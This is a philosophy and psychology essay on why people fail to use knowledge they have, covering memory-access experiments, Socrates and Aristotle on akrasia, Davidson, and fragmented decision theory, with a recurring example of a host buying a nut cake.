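# Knowledge that people have but do not use when they choose

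## What does it mean to have knowledge and not use it?

People sometimes act against things they know. For example, a woman is giving a dinner for friends and has known for years that one of them is allergic to nuts. She stops at a bakery, likes the look of a walnut cake and buys it for dessert. If the baker had asked whether any of her guests had an allergy, she would have named the friend at once and added, truthfully, that she would hate to make him ill. But neither her knowledge of the allergy nor her wish to avoid making him ill affected what she bought.

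Philosophers have discussed such lapses since Aristotle, who distinguished having knowledge from using it, and psychologists reached a similar distinction by studying forgetting. The lapses are puzzling because ordinary explanations of a bad choice, such as ignorance or indifference, do not fit. The host cared about her friend and had the relevant knowledge in memory, but she did not use it when she chose at the counter.

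### Possession and access

A person *possesses* a piece of information or a value if it is stored, so that some suitable question or cue would bring it out. A person has *access* to it if they can use it at once in their current situation. The host possesses the fact about the allergy the whole time, but she may not have access to it while she is looking at cakes. *Fragmentation and information access* (Elga and Rayo, 2019) uses "accessible" in much this sense, and includes "access tables" that list what a person can reach in which situation. A *cue* is anything in the situation or in thought that brings a stored item to mind, such as the baker's question, a warning label, or a text message from the friend. A *stored value* is a standard or goal that a person sincerely holds, whether or not it is in mind, such as the host's wish to serve nothing that would hurt a guest.

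It is easy to define having knowledge too narrowly or too widely. Philosophers have a parallel dispute about what evidence a person has at a given moment, and *Evidentialism, Knowledge, and Evidence Possession* (Perrine, 2018) examines the main answers. If people had only what is in their minds right now, they would lose nearly everything they know each time they fell asleep. If they had everything stored in memory, a woman in her thirties would have the memory that it rained on a certain day in March when she was three, even though it would take years of training and therapy to recover it. On a middle view, people have whatever they would bring to mind on considering the question. Perrine objects with the case of a researcher whose own studies support a conclusion about child development, but who thinks of his racial prejudices instead whenever he considers it. He could summarise the studies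 for anyone who asked, so it would be odd to say he does not have that evidence.

The definition above gives the natural answer in all these cases. The researcher would recall the studies if asked a plain question, but no ordinary question would bring back the rainy day. The word "suitable" is vague, because nobody can say exactly how much prompting is too much. This vagueness doesn't matter for the allergy, which the host would name within a second of being asked.

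### Words that students had and could not recall

Most people have failed to recall an acquaintance's name, then remembered it later or picked it out at once from a list. Koriat (2000) uses this example to argue that memory holds far more than a person can retrieve at any one time. An anecdote can't show how large the difference is, so an experimenter needs to compare two groups that learned the same things in the same way and differ only in the cues they get when they try to remember.

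Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, ran that experiment with high-school students in the Toronto area and analysed answers from 929 of them. Each student heard a tape recording of one list of words, once. The words were grouped by category, and each category's name came before its words, so a student might hear "crimes" and then "treason" and "theft". The students were told to remember the words but not the category names. There were nine lists, of 12, 24 or 48 words, with one, two or four words in each category. For the recall test, half the students in each class got a booklet with the category names printed in it, and the other half got one with only numbered blank lines. Nobody had told them that the booklets would differ, so both halves had been treated the same until then and should, on average, have had the same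 words in memory.

The students with category names recalled more words on all nine lists. The difference was statistically significant on every list except the easiest, which had 12 words in only three categories. The gap was largest on the list of 48 words that each had a category of their own. Students with blank lines recalled about 16 of those words and students with category names recalled about 35, a difference of 19.8 words, or 126%.

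Students who were given category names may have guessed some words instead of remembering them. A student who sees "crimes", for example, may write "theft" without remembering it. Tulving and Pearlstone checked this against norms that showed how often people produce a given word when asked for members of a category. On the list with the smallest significant gap between the groups, which had 24 words in six categories, students with category names wrote down 3.1 more words on average than the others. Lucky guesses would account for about 0.16 of a correct word, but the actual gain was 1.7 correct words. For the 48-category list, the same norms suggest that a student who guessed at each of the roughly 32 words that did not come unaided would get about two right, while the actual gap between the groups was nearly twenty.

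With category names, the students recalled words from more of the categories, but they recalled no more words from each category they reached than the other group did. On the lists where a category held more than one word, both groups averaged 2.32 words per category reached.

Everyone then took a second test, this time with category names. The students who had begun with blank lines now recalled more words on every list except the easy one, though still not quite as many as the others. Those who had the names from the start scored almost the same as before (21.17 words, then 21.20), so a second attempt alone did not help. Tulving and Pearlstone were wary of concluding much more from this test, since the first attempt could have changed what was in memory. Their main conclusion, that one cannot tell what a person has stored from what the person recalls, rests on the first test. They call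 stored words "available" and reachable ones "accessible", which correspond to possession and access in this report.

Memory may still lose some information. Even with the category names, students missed about 13 of the 48 words, and the experiment cannot show whether those words were gone from memory or could have been recalled with a better cue.

The basic finding has lasted. Lohnas, Polyn and Kahana (2026), in *Specialized recall procedures*, call the original study perhaps the most influential of its type. They also describe a later study in which patients with damage to the left frontal lobe did worse than comparison subjects at recalling categorised lists freely, but not when the experimenters supplied the categories. The size of the effect varies a good deal, however. Unsworth, Spillers and Brewer (2012), in *Working memory capacity and retrieval limitations from long-term memory*,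 gave 60 people lists of 24 words in just four categories, and recall rose only from 58% to 65% when they named the category. A small gain is to be expected with so few categories to forget. More surprisingly, when the words came in mixed order, people with a high working memory capacity (the ability to hold things in mind while doing something else) recalled fewer words with the category names (64%) than without them (71%). Even a relevant cue can fail to match the way a person has stored something. Lohnas and colleagues think that these people had probably linked the words by the order in which they saw them, and that these links did not help when the experimenter asked for one category at a time.

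The word lists also can't fully explain the walnut cake. The students knew they were taking a memory test and were trying to remember, whereas the host was just buying dessert. Even if she had remembered the allergy, she could still have bought the cake.

### Four ways to buy the wrong cake

In *retrieval failure*, a person knows something but does not think of it. The host compares prices, wonders how many people the cake will serve, and never thinks of the allergy. Of the four, this is closest to what happened to the students with blank lines.

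Suppose instead that the allergy has been on her mind all day, and she has left the peanuts out of the salad. At the bakery she chooses a carrot cake. She knows that this bakery puts walnuts in its carrot cake, but she does not connect that with the allergy. This is *application failure*, in which the item comes to mind or is active but the person does not connect it with the case at hand.

She might also make the connection and buy the cake anyway. Perhaps she makes it only when the cake is in its box and there is a queue behind her, or she makes it in time but dismisses it because the cake is beautiful and he can always skip dessert. In a *weighting failure*, the person connects the item with the case, but does so too late or gives it too little weight to decide the choice. Her own values determine what counts as too little. If she ranks a handsome table above a guest's health, she has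 chosen badly, but in line with her values. It is a weighting failure only if she holds that his health should have settled the matter.

In *execution failure*, the person decides in line with what they know but then does something else. The host settles on a lemon tart, gets talking to the baker, asks for "the usual" and walks out with the walnut cake. Elga and Rayo discuss a similar slip, which they take from the philosopher Tamar Gendler. A traveller who has left her wallet at home borrows money from a friend, then reaches for her wallet to put the money away.

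All four hosts come home with nuts, so the purchase alone does not show which failure occurred. Different help would have worked in each case. A question from the baker about allergies would probably have helped the host who had forgotten, but it would have done little for the one who asked for "the usual", since she had already taken the allergy into account. One purchase can also involve more than one failure. A host who remembers the allergy only at the till has already had a retrieval failure and may then have a weighting failure.

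### Telling unused knowledge from ignorance

Another host might buy the same cake because nobody told her about the allergy. The simplest way to tell the two hosts apart is to mention the allergy to each of them. The host who was never told will say "I had no idea", while the one who knew will say "I knew that already", probably with some embarrassment.

In ordinary speech, we can say that someone knows a fact even when they fail to use it. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Knowledge Without Belief?* (2006), imagines a driver who has read that a bridge is closed but heads for it the next day out of habit. When she remembers the closure, she can tell a passenger both that she forgot and that she knew, and neither remark sounds wrong. Elga and Rayo make a similar point with a puzzle that asks for an English word ending in "mt". Many people are stuck for a while, even though they have all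 the information they need. If someone had told them beforehand that "dreamt" ends in "mt", they would have replied that they already knew that.

Not everyone will agree that the driver "knows" at the moment she passes her turning. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011), in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, put a version of the story to passers-by on a university campus. Of 30 people, 67% said the driver knew the bridge was closed; of another 30, 50% said he believed it. That difference means little with samples this small, but over five similar stories the figures were 77% for knowledge and 41% for belief. They favour the explanation that knowledge is a capacity to get something right, while belief is a tendency to act on it. Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief*, reply that stored information is also a belief, in the sense of a standing disposition,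 even when panic temporarily blocks access to it. When they reworded the questions to bring out that sense, people's answers no longer separated knowledge from belief. The two sides disagree about the word "belief", but both accept that someone can know a thing and be temporarily unable to access it, which is all the prompt test requires.

One of the five stories shows why a tester should not give up after one question. A student has memorised the year of Queen Elizabeth's death. When the teacher announces that there is a minute left, the student panics, nothing comes to mind, and she writes 1603, which feels to her like a guess. Anyone who judged her by her state of mind in that minute would think she didn't know the date, but she might have recalled it in a calmer moment or with another cue.

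A positive answer can mislead as well, because a prompt may teach something new. Say the host buys a frangipane tart, and someone tells her that frangipane contains almonds. She knew about the allergy but may never have known about the almonds, in which case she lacked a fact rather than failing to use one. People are also poor judges of what they knew a minute ago. In *The Illusory-Knowledge Effect* (Begg, Robertson and colleagues, 1996), people studied factual statements and then took a general knowledge test, where they were told to write only the answers they would have recalled without studying. They wrote about 20% too many. In *I Knew It All Along, Unless I Had to Work to Learn* (2009), people overrated their earlier knowledge more when they were simply given the answers than when they had studied for 20 minutes to learn them. A prompt that states the forgotten fact also gives the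 answer, so it is safer to ask the host "Can everyone eat this?" and see whether she mentions the allergy herself.

A person may profess a value that they do not hold. Any host will say that a guest's health matters more than the look of the table, but some will say it out of politeness. The cases where people are sincere are harder. Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, describes a professor who argues with conviction that all races are equally intelligent, but is more surprised when a Black student says something insightful than when a white student does. He also describes a convert to Stoicism who can recite the arguments that death is not bad and finds them compelling, but trembles on the battlefield. In his view, it is not quite right to say either that such people believe what they profess or that they don't.

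"Of course I care about that" is therefore weaker evidence than "I knew he was allergic". The host can support the claim about the allergy by saying who is allergic and to what, but she has no comparable way to support the claim that she cares. Her behaviour once she has the value in mind is more informative. If someone reminds her of it at the till and she changes the cake, she probably held the value all along. If she buys the cake anyway, she may have had a weighting failure, or she may never have cared as much as she said, and one choice isn't enough to tell which.

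## Can a person know what is best and still do something else?

A host who remembers the allergy at the till but still buys the walnut cake seems to know what is best and do something else. Philosophers call acting against one's own judgement of what is best *akrasia*, or weakness of will. If it happens as it seems to, bringing knowledge to mind is not always enough to make a person act on it. Socrates argued that it never happens, and that people who seem to act against their knowledge do not really have it.

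### Socrates' argument

In Plato's dialogue *Protagoras*, Socrates says people commonly think that anger, pleasure, pain, love or fear can drag knowledge about like a slave. They say they know what is best but fail to do it because pleasure overcomes them. Socrates thinks this explanation is absurd.

Socrates first asks why people call some pleasures bad. Someone who drinks too much enjoys it at the time, so the harm must come from what follows, such as disease and poverty, and those are bad because they hurt. In the same way, people call surgery and military service good, although they are painful, because they bring health and safety later. Socrates concludes that "good" and "bad" mean pleasure and pain, so he replaces "pleasure" with "good". The man who does something bad because pleasure overcomes him now does it because the good overcomes him. That good must be smaller than the bad,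 or he would have made no mistake. So he has knowingly taken more pain for less pleasure, and Socrates does not believe that anyone would do that.

Socrates thinks that people who seem to be overcome by pleasure are measuring badly. Pleasures, like objects, look larger when they are near, so the drinker overrates tonight's wine relative to tomorrow's headache. Someone who could measure pleasures and pains correctly at any distance would choose correctly. Socrates therefore calls what people describe as being overcome by pleasure "ignorance in the highest degree". He extends this from knowledge to belief, claiming that nobody who even thinks a better action is open to him will do the worse one.

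The argument has two weak points. First, it depends on measuring pleasure and pain on a single scale, and Socrates admits that all his conclusions rest on this. Protagoras had said earlier that some pleasant things are not good. If health matters in some way that wine cannot make up for, a man who gives up health for wine is not just miscounting units of the same thing. Second, Socrates assumes that whoever measures correctly will choose accordingly. People who complain of weakness deny this. A drinker can work out that the headache will outweigh the pleasure and still pour another glass.

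### Aristotle's ways of knowing

In Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that Socrates' view plainly conflicts with experience, since the akratic person does not think the act is good until the passion comes on. But he too finds it strange that someone could act against knowledge that is fully present. In the third chapter, he tries to solve this by distinguishing several ways of knowing a thing and arguing that akrasia is strange only for some of them.

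Other philosophers had suggested that people who act against their view of what is best have only an opinion about it, not knowledge. Aristotle answers that some people are as sure of their opinions as others are of what they know, so this distinction does not explain how people can act against what they believe is best.

He begins instead with the difference between having knowledge and using it. Oranli (2013), in *Aristotle's Akrasia*, compares it to the difference between being able to speak German and speaking it. Someone who is not thinking of what they know can easily act against it, like the host who never thinks of the allergy while she looks at cakes. Using knowledge takes more than having access to it, since she might be able to recall the allergy at once and still not be using it.

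Next, Aristotle considers the *practical syllogism*, a piece of reasoning about what to do. It draws a conclusion from a universal premise about a kind of thing and a particular premise about the case at hand. In his example, a man may know that dry food is good for everyone, that he is a man, and that a certain kind of food is dry, but not know or not notice that the food in front of him is of that kind. The application failure of the host who bought the carrot cake was similar, because she used the universal premise about nuts but not the particular one about the cake.

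Someone who knows a fact but has not thought of it can usually state it when asked. Aristotle thinks strong passion can make knowledge less accessible than that. Anger and sexual desire alter the body, and people in that state have their knowledge only as someone asleep, mad or drunk has it. They may still say the right words, just as drunk men recite the verses of the philosopher Empedocles and new students string together sentences they do not yet understand. Aristotle says akratic people talk the way actors do. If he is right, the baker's question about allergies is a weaker test than it seemed, because a host could answer correctly without grasping at that moment what the answer means for the cake.

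Finally, Aristotle describes a person with something sweet in front of them. They hold a universal rule against tasting it, but they also believe that everything sweet is pleasant, and they see that this thing is sweet. They have an appetite for it, and appetite can move the body, so they eat. He says the rule conflicts with the desire, not with the belief that sweet things are pleasant.

He never states the rule, and this leaves a gap. If it is "eat nothing sweet", then "this is sweet" completes both lines of reasoning, and the eater should conclude at once that they must not eat. The medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas filled the gap in his commentary on the *Ethics*, as Barnwell explains in *Aquinas's Two Different Accounts of Akrasia*. Aquinas made the rule depend on the time of day:

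| | Reasoning against eating | Reasoning for eating |
|---|---|---|
| Universal premise | Eat no sweets at the wrong time | Everything sweet is pleasant |
| Particular premise | This is sweet, and this is the wrong time | This is sweet |
| Conclusion | Do not eat this | This is pleasant |

The eater notices that the food is sweet but does not use the fact that this is the wrong time to eat, and so completes only the reasoning in favor of eating. In his theological works, Aquinas uses the example of fornication. He thinks it is wrong at any time, so he cannot add a condition to the rule against it. The akratic person in this example uses "this is pleasurable" but fails to use "this is fornication". In both versions the person fails to use a particular fact, although Barnwell suggests that Aquinas's akratic may still conclude that the act is forbidden.

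### What does the akratic person fail to know?

Near the end of the chapter, Aristotle says that the akratic person either lacks the *teleutaia protasis* or has it only as the drunk man has the verses he recites. Ross's translation of the *Nicomachean Ethics* gives the term as "the last premiss", but scholars disagree about what Aristotle meant by it.

Ross, W. F. R. Hardie, J. O. Urmson and David Bostock follow the traditional reading of the phrase, on which the person fails to know the particular premise. Aristotle describes the missing item as an opinion about something perceived, which fits "this is sweet". He also normally uses *protasis* for a premise when he discusses syllogisms. He writes that someone who puts both premises together must act at once if they can and nothing prevents them. Since the akratic person does not abstain, these readers infer that the person never concluded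 that they should abstain.

Moss (2009) reports in *Akrasia and Perceptual Illusion* that Ross complained that the view he found in Aristotle's text leaves no room for a moral struggle and cannot explain how the knowledge came to be absent. Yet Aristotle says elsewhere that something in the akratic person fights against reason.

Anthony Kenny, Gerasimos Santas and David Charles hold that the person fails to know the conclusion, a reading that Moss traces back to the medieval commentator Walter Burleigh. *Akrasia and conflict in the Nicomachean Ethics* (Erginel, 2016) defends a version of it. *Protasis* can also mean "proposition", and Aristotle uses it at least once for the conclusion of a syllogism, so the last *protasis* could be "I should not eat this". The sentence about acting at once is compatible with this reading if a person's own desires can prevent them from acting. In the next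 sentence, Aristotle uses the same verb for the way a universal premise opposes tasting, so what prevents an action need not be an outside force. People could therefore reach the right conclusion and then lose their knowledge of it when appetite takes over.

Sarah Broadie thinks that at least some akratic people lack no relevant knowledge. On her reading, using practical knowledge fully means acting on it, so Aristotle's "ignorance" just means failing to act on it. She points out that actors can feel their lines, and that Aristotle lets akratic people plot cleverly to get what they want, which suggests they are thinking clearly. Aristotle also writes that people who lose their reason for a moment are less bad than those who "retain their reason but disobey it".

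One line in the chapter counts heavily against her. Aristotle says that akratic people later lose their ignorance and regain their knowledge, as a drunk or sleeping person does. Richard Kraut, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alternate Readings of Aristotle on Akrasia*, objects that people can't regain an action they failed to perform, only the recognition that they acted wrongly. Erginel adds that the *Nicomachean Ethics* uses the Greek word for ignorance 23 times, always for some lack of understanding. When Aristotle describes some akratic people as retaining their reason, he could mean that they had it while they deliberated.

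The conclusion reading fits the text best, because it allows for both struggle and later recovery. Moss explains how the two could go together by comparing akrasia to an optical illusion. The sun looks a foot wide even to people who believe it is larger than the inhabited earth. In another of Aristotle's examples, feverish people see animals in the lines on a wall. When the fever is mild, they notice that the animals are not real, but when it is severe, they move as if the animals were real. Similarly, a cake can look good to someone who knows better. They struggle at first, but if the appetite becomes strong enough, it drives out the knowledge that would have held them back, and the struggle ends. Erginel also places the struggle before the act, and perhaps after it, but not during it.

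The chapter may not be meant to explain akrasia at all. Broadie thinks Aristotle offers ignorance as a description of the failure, not as its cause. Oranli, following Filip Grgic, argues that no account of what akratic people know can fully explain akrasia, because it is a settled disposition that comes from habit. Erginel notes that Aristotle never says akratic people have the particular premise and fail to use it, so the early distinctions may just be tools for what follows. Those distinctions show only that someone can act against what they know. But Aristotle introduces the passage about sweet food as an inquiry into the cause, and the cause he names there is appetite. Appetite may work through ignorance, but on his account a person without the appetite would not have eaten the sweet.

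### The impetuous and the weak

In the seventh chapter, Aristotle divides akratic people into two groups, which Ross's translation calls the impetuous and the weak. Impetuous people are quick or intense by temperament and follow their first impression without deliberating. Weak people deliberate and reach a decision, but then fail to keep to it because of passion.

This contrast helps to separate retrieval failure from what can go wrong later. An impetuous host sees the cake and buys it before anything she knows about her guests comes to mind. A weak host has already remembered the allergy, seen that it rules out the cake and decided against buying it, so her problem is not a failure to remember. Impetuosity need not involve retrieval failure, though, because an impetuous person might have the fact in mind and not stop to apply it. On Erginel's reading, a weak person also loses their grasp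 of what is best, but only after having it. Erginel's example is a dieter who fully understands that he should not eat a slice of chocolate cake, loses his grasp of this as he eats, and regrets it afterwards.

Aristotle thinks different things help the impetuous and the weak. People who see a temptation coming and rouse themselves in advance can resist it, he says, just as it is hard to tickle someone who has just been tickling you. A warning gives impetuous people a chance to deliberate, which weak people have already done. Aristotle applies a proverb to someone who is convinced of the right course and still does not take it: "If water chokes you, what will you wash it down with?" He does not think such people are hopeless, since they feel remorse, but he considers the impetuous easier to cure.

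### Davidson's case for clear-eyed akrasia

Some modern philosophers have sided with Socrates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) sets out an argument that R. M. Hare made in 1952. Hare held that to judge sincerely that one ought to do something is to accept a command to oneself, and that nobody sincerely accepts a command without obeying it if they can. He concluded that people who seem to act against their own judgment either cannot help themselves or mean only that others would say they ought to act differently. J. L. Austin's well-known example seems to fit neither description. A diner at a college table takes two portions of ice cream when there is one for each person, but he does not snatch or gobble. Austin remarked that people often give in to temptation "with calm and even with finesse".

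Donald Davidson, in "How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?" (1970), argued that people do act against judgements they are fully aware of. By his definition, a person acts akratically if they intentionally do one thing while believing that they could do another and judging that the other would be better, all things considered. This definition is broader than Aristotle's strict sense of akrasia, which involves bodily pleasure and a correct judgement. A man who wrongly believes that fish is bad for him, and eats it anyway, is akratic for Davidson but not, strictly, for Aristotle. The host who asks for "the usual" by mistake is not akratic on either view.

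Davidson's difficulty was that he also accepted two principles that seem to make akrasia impossible:

- If a person wants to do A more than B, and thinks they are free to do either, then they will do A if they intentionally do either one.
- If a person judges that A would be better than B, then they want to do A more than B.

Together these imply that nobody intentionally does B while judging that A would be better.

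Davidson's solution depends on the words "all things considered". When people deliberate, they make judgements that are relative to reasons. For example, they may judge that staying at home is better in light of the price, but that going to Paris is better in light of the food. Even a judgement in light of every reason they have is relative to those reasons, and they must take a further step to conclude outright that one option is better. The Stanford entry compares this to a detective who thinks that all the evidence so far points to Colonel Mustard but has not yet concluded that Mustard is guilty. Davidson's two principles apply only to outright judgements. A drinker can therefore hold that all her reasons favour stopping, never reach the outright judgement that stopping is better, and go on drinking without breaking either principle.

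Davidson adds, as Tenenbaum explains in *A Companion to the Philosophy of Action*, that the akratic person makes an outright judgement in favour of what they do. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare illustrate this with a cake. The eater judges that her reasons, taken together, favour leaving it, but she bases her outright judgement on how delicious it is. She has not contradicted herself, but she is irrational, because she has broken what Davidson calls the principle of continence, which requires people to do what they judge best given all the relevant reasons they have. She thought of her health, connected it with this cake and gave it due weight when she considered her reasons, but it did not decide her choice. This is therefore a weighting failure without a retrieval failure.

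Many philosophers think that people can act against their own judgment in ways that Davidson ruled out. Michael Bratman imagines Sam, who is depressed and has drunk most of a bottle of wine although he has to get up early. When a friend asks how he can think that drinking is best, Sam replies that he doesn't. He thinks it would be best to abstain, but he is drinking anyway. Davidson has to say that Sam has not judged outright that abstaining is better, but nothing in the story suggests this.

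### Can Aristotle reply?

Sam's case is weak evidence against Aristotle, because Sam has drunk most of a bottle of wine. Aristotle could say that Sam talks about abstaining the way a drunk man recites Empedocles, without grasping what he is saying.

Austin's diner is harder to dismiss because he is sober and composed. Erginel answers that passion need not cloud the whole mind. The diner could lose his grasp of just one conclusion, that he should leave the second portion, while remaining calm, polite and well coordinated. Aristotle also never says that the appetite is irresistible, so he can still blame the diner, whereas Hare cannot if the diner is unable to help himself. The diner may also have been clear about the matter a moment before he reached for the dish, and again a moment after, but not as he reached. His memory of the evening is unlikely to settle what he grasped at that instant.

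This reply is consistent, but if Aristotle can discount whatever the diner says and infers the clouding only from the fact that the diner took the ice cream, no case could count against him. He needs some sign of clouding apart from the act itself. Erginel suggests one possible sign, which is that a drunk reciter may put the verses in the wrong order and not notice. If the diner, spoon in hand, could explain which colleague will go without, answer an objection he had not heard before and spot a flaw in his own excuse, it would be hard to maintain that he was only repeating words. Davidson was certain that akratic actions exist, but he admitted that this cannot be proved.

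Clear-eyed akrasia can be explained without appealing to ignorance. Alfred Mele suggests that the strength of a person's desire may not match how much they value its object, for instance because a reward is close at hand. Socrates thought that nearness distorts people's judgement of what is better, but on Mele's view the judgement can stay accurate while the desire grows too strong. His critics worry that a person whose desire is so far out of line with their judgement is no longer acting freely.

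Aristotle's account therefore works well for the host who forgets the allergy and the host who does not connect it with the carrot cake. It also describes a person who can say the right thing without fully understanding it, which a simple question would not reveal. It does not cover someone who keeps the right conclusion clearly in mind and acts against it. Unless everyone who seems to do this is actually failing to think clearly in some hidden way, unused knowledge in Aristotle's sense only partly explains akrasia.

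People can also fail to use what they know when they judge what is best. The Stanford entry discusses Huckleberry Finn, who thinks he ought to hand over his friend Jim, an escaped slave, but cannot bring himself to do it. Huck bases his judgement on the property rights of Jim's owner and leaves out something important that he already had, his affection for Jim. He acts against that judgement, and what he does is better than what he thinks he should do.

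Aristotle also does not explain how a person can have knowledge that is out of reach and later get it back. He says the process is the same as when someone sobers up or wakes, and that for an account of it "we must go to the professors of natural science".

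## How can a mind hold information it cannot reach?

Aristotle left it to natural scientists to explain how knowledge goes out of reach and comes back. Some philosophers have since taken on the smaller task of describing what a person can reach in each situation and working out what the person will choose as a result. They start from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, because its standard version cannot represent someone who knows something but fails to use it.

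### Why one set of probabilities is not enough

Standard decision theory uses two sets of numbers to describe a person. Probabilities measure how likely the person thinks things are, and values measure how good or bad each outcome would be by the person's own standards. The *expected utility* of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A rational person chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

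Suppose the host is choosing between a nut cake and a plain cake. She values the nut cake at 10 if it harms nobody and at −1000 if it makes a guest ill. She values the plain cake at 6. If p is the probability that the nut cake will harm a guest, its expected utility is

10 × (1 − p) − 1000 × p = 10 − 1010p

This is more than 6 only if p is below about 0.004. So if she buys the nut cake, the theory implies that she puts the chance of harm at less than 1 in 250. But if the baker had asked about allergies, she would have told him that the cake was almost certain to make her friend ill. No single value of p fits both the purchase and the answer. A value in between, such as 0.5, fits neither, because she would then hesitate over the baker's question and buy the plain cake.

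Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, objects that a single set of probabilities makes all of a person's beliefs "always on". His example is Lucille, who cannot name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music* but says "Yes, of course" when someone asks whether the name was Gretl. Both questions call for the same information.

A defender of the standard theory could say that one of the two behaviours, like a reflex, does not come from beliefs. Egan answers with a story from a friend whose television went dark in a power cut. The friend decided to check his email instead and went upstairs to turn on the computer. This was deliberate, so it is hard to explain without his beliefs, yet he knew that the computer needed electricity.

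Another defence of the standard theory is that the baker's question changes the host's probabilities, raising p from almost zero to almost one. Elga and Rayo ask what would explain such a jump, since she learns nothing new about her friend from the question. If nothing in her mind explains it, the theory has left her memories out of her mental state. If her memory explains it, a full description of her mind has to include which memories she can recall in which situations, and the standard theory has no place for that.

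### Lewis's two maps

The philosopher David Lewis proposed an answer in "Logic for Equivocators" (1982), using a mistake of his own. He used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These three beliefs cannot all be true. Lewis concluded that his beliefs were broken into fragments, which were active in different situations and never all at once.

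In Egan's version of the story, Lewis points across the street when someone on Nassau Street asks him the way north, and along the track when someone asks him on the train. Egan argues that it would not help to describe Lewis as having a single set of beliefs that contains contradictions. Lewis followed one sensible map on the street and a different sensible map on the train, and did not act as if he thought Princeton's layout was impossible. Someone else could have the same two maps and use them the other way round, so a description of Lewis also has to include when he used each.

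Robert Stalnaker developed the idea in his book *Inquiry* (1984). He thought a person can be in two stable belief states at once, each of which explains what they do in some situations. All of a person's actions could then be rational even if no single view of the world guided them all. Egan adapts one of Stalnaker's examples, a student called Ron who plays expert chess in a common room while giving his classmates sincere but terrible advice about their games. Ron does both in the same place at the same time, so the knowledge he can use must also depend on whether he is playing or advising.

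### Access tables

In the early 1980s, computer hackers prized reverse phone books, which listed people by number instead of by name. A hacker who had only a number could look up its owner's name and use it to gain the person's trust over the phone. An ordinary phone book for the same area contained the same entries, but finding the name that went with a number could mean reading hundreds of pages. Elga and Rayo use the two books to show that the same information can be easy to reach for one purpose and hard for another.

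The next example is a man called Jack, who rarely sees his neighbour Beatrice Ogden. If someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he replies at once that she lives in apartment 23-H. If someone asks who lives in 23-H, he groans and says he knows, but he cannot recall the name. He could redirect a letter addressed to her, but he could not greet her by name through the door.

An access table records this kind of difference. Each row lists a type of choice situation, which Elga and Rayo call a *choice condition*, and the information the person can use in it. The fact about Beatrice Ogden appears in Jack's row for "given a name, asked for the apartment" but not in his row for "given an apartment, asked for the name".

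To connect access with choice, Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, put a set of probabilities in each row of their table. They return to the puzzle about an English word ending in "MT" and imagine someone who is stuck on it. She gives a high probability to "dreamt" being an English word with that spelling in the row for when the word is on her mind, and a low probability in the row for when it is not. Elga and Rayo hold that what a person believes depends on the whole table, and that she believes something if the table predicts enough of what a believer would typically say and do. She would use "dreamt" correctly in an essay, so she counts as believing it is a word even while she is stuck on the puzzle.

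They then state the *Fragmented Choice Rule*: in choice condition c, a person should choose the option with the highest expected utility relative to P_c, the probabilities in row c of the person's table. If the table has only one row, this is the same as the standard rule.

The host's table needs at least two rows. Her probability of harm might be 0.98 when the baker asks about allergies and 0.002 when she chooses a dessert without thinking of her friend. The lower figure could be the probability of harm she would give for a guest she knew nothing about.

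| Choice condition | Probability of harm | Nut cake | Plain cake | Choice under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The baker asks about allergies | 0.98 | −979.8 | 6 | Plain cake |
| Choosing a dessert, friend out of mind | 0.002 | 7.98 | 6 | Nut cake |

In both rows, she cares equally about her friend's health, whether she is at the counter or the baker asks. She buys the nut cake at the counter because she fails to retrieve what she knows, so the harm looks too unlikely to matter.

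### Was it rational to buy the nut cake?

The rule appears to permit the purchase, which is troubling if the friend ends up in hospital. Egan (2021), in *Comments on Elga and Rayo, “Fragmentation and Logical Omniscience”*, points out that the rule covers only one way of choosing badly, making poor use of the information one has in mind. People can also have the wrong information in mind. He imagines himself working on his comments because he has forgotten that he promised to collect his children from school. Given what he has in mind, working is his best choice, but he ought to have the promise in mind.

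"Rational" therefore has a narrow meaning here, and it does not excuse the host. She can still be faulted for not thinking of something that mattered at that counter, though not for keeping most of what she knows out of mind, since people cannot search their whole memory before every purchase. Egan compares two drivers in Baltimore. One has only his knowledge of Baltimore in mind, which is all he needs, while the other has only his knowledge of a different city in mind. The second driver is clearly doing badly, but Egan leaves open whether he is irrational or failing in some other way.

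Elga and Rayo can also criticise the host on other grounds, because they count thinking as something a person can choose to do. In one of their cases, Sherlock Holmes's enemy Moriarty arranges for someone to offer Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if a long logical sentence is true. The sentence is a contradiction, but Watson cannot see that at a glance. Besides taking or refusing the bet, he can stop and examine part of the sentence, and the Fragmented Choice Rule applies to that option too. If his present row makes it likely that he will learn something worth the effort, he should examine it. Elga and Rayo conclude that rationality often requires people to think in ways that bring their scattered information together.

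The host could likewise have stopped to ask herself whether everyone coming to dinner could eat nuts. Suppose this would be sure to bring an allergy to mind if there was one, and that she would then buy the plain cake. At the counter she gives that a probability of 0.002, so the expected utility of thinking first is

0.998 × 10 + 0.002 × 6 = 9.992

minus whatever the effort costs her. Buying the nut cake at once scores 7.98. Even with her friend out of mind, then, she should think first unless doing so costs her more than about 2 points, which is half of what she would lose by having a plain cake instead of a harmless nut cake. The nut cake beats the plain cake in that row, but it does not beat a moment's thought.

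However, the result depends heavily on the 0.002. If she were thinking so little about her friend that she put the chance of harm at one in a million, thinking first would gain her only about a thousandth of a point, and under the rule she could buy the cake straight away. Stopping to think would also matter less if she expected the question to bring nothing to mind. The rule bases the need to think on the same row that lacks the fact, so it can require less thought from people who have forgotten more.

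This account also risks a regress, because deciding whether to think takes some thought, and so does deciding whether to make that decision. Elga and Rayo accept that at some point a person must just pick something, and they leave the problem for further work. They intend the table as an observer's description of a person, not as sums people do in their heads, so the host could satisfy the rule simply by habitually asking who is coming before she buys food.

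### Values that are out of reach

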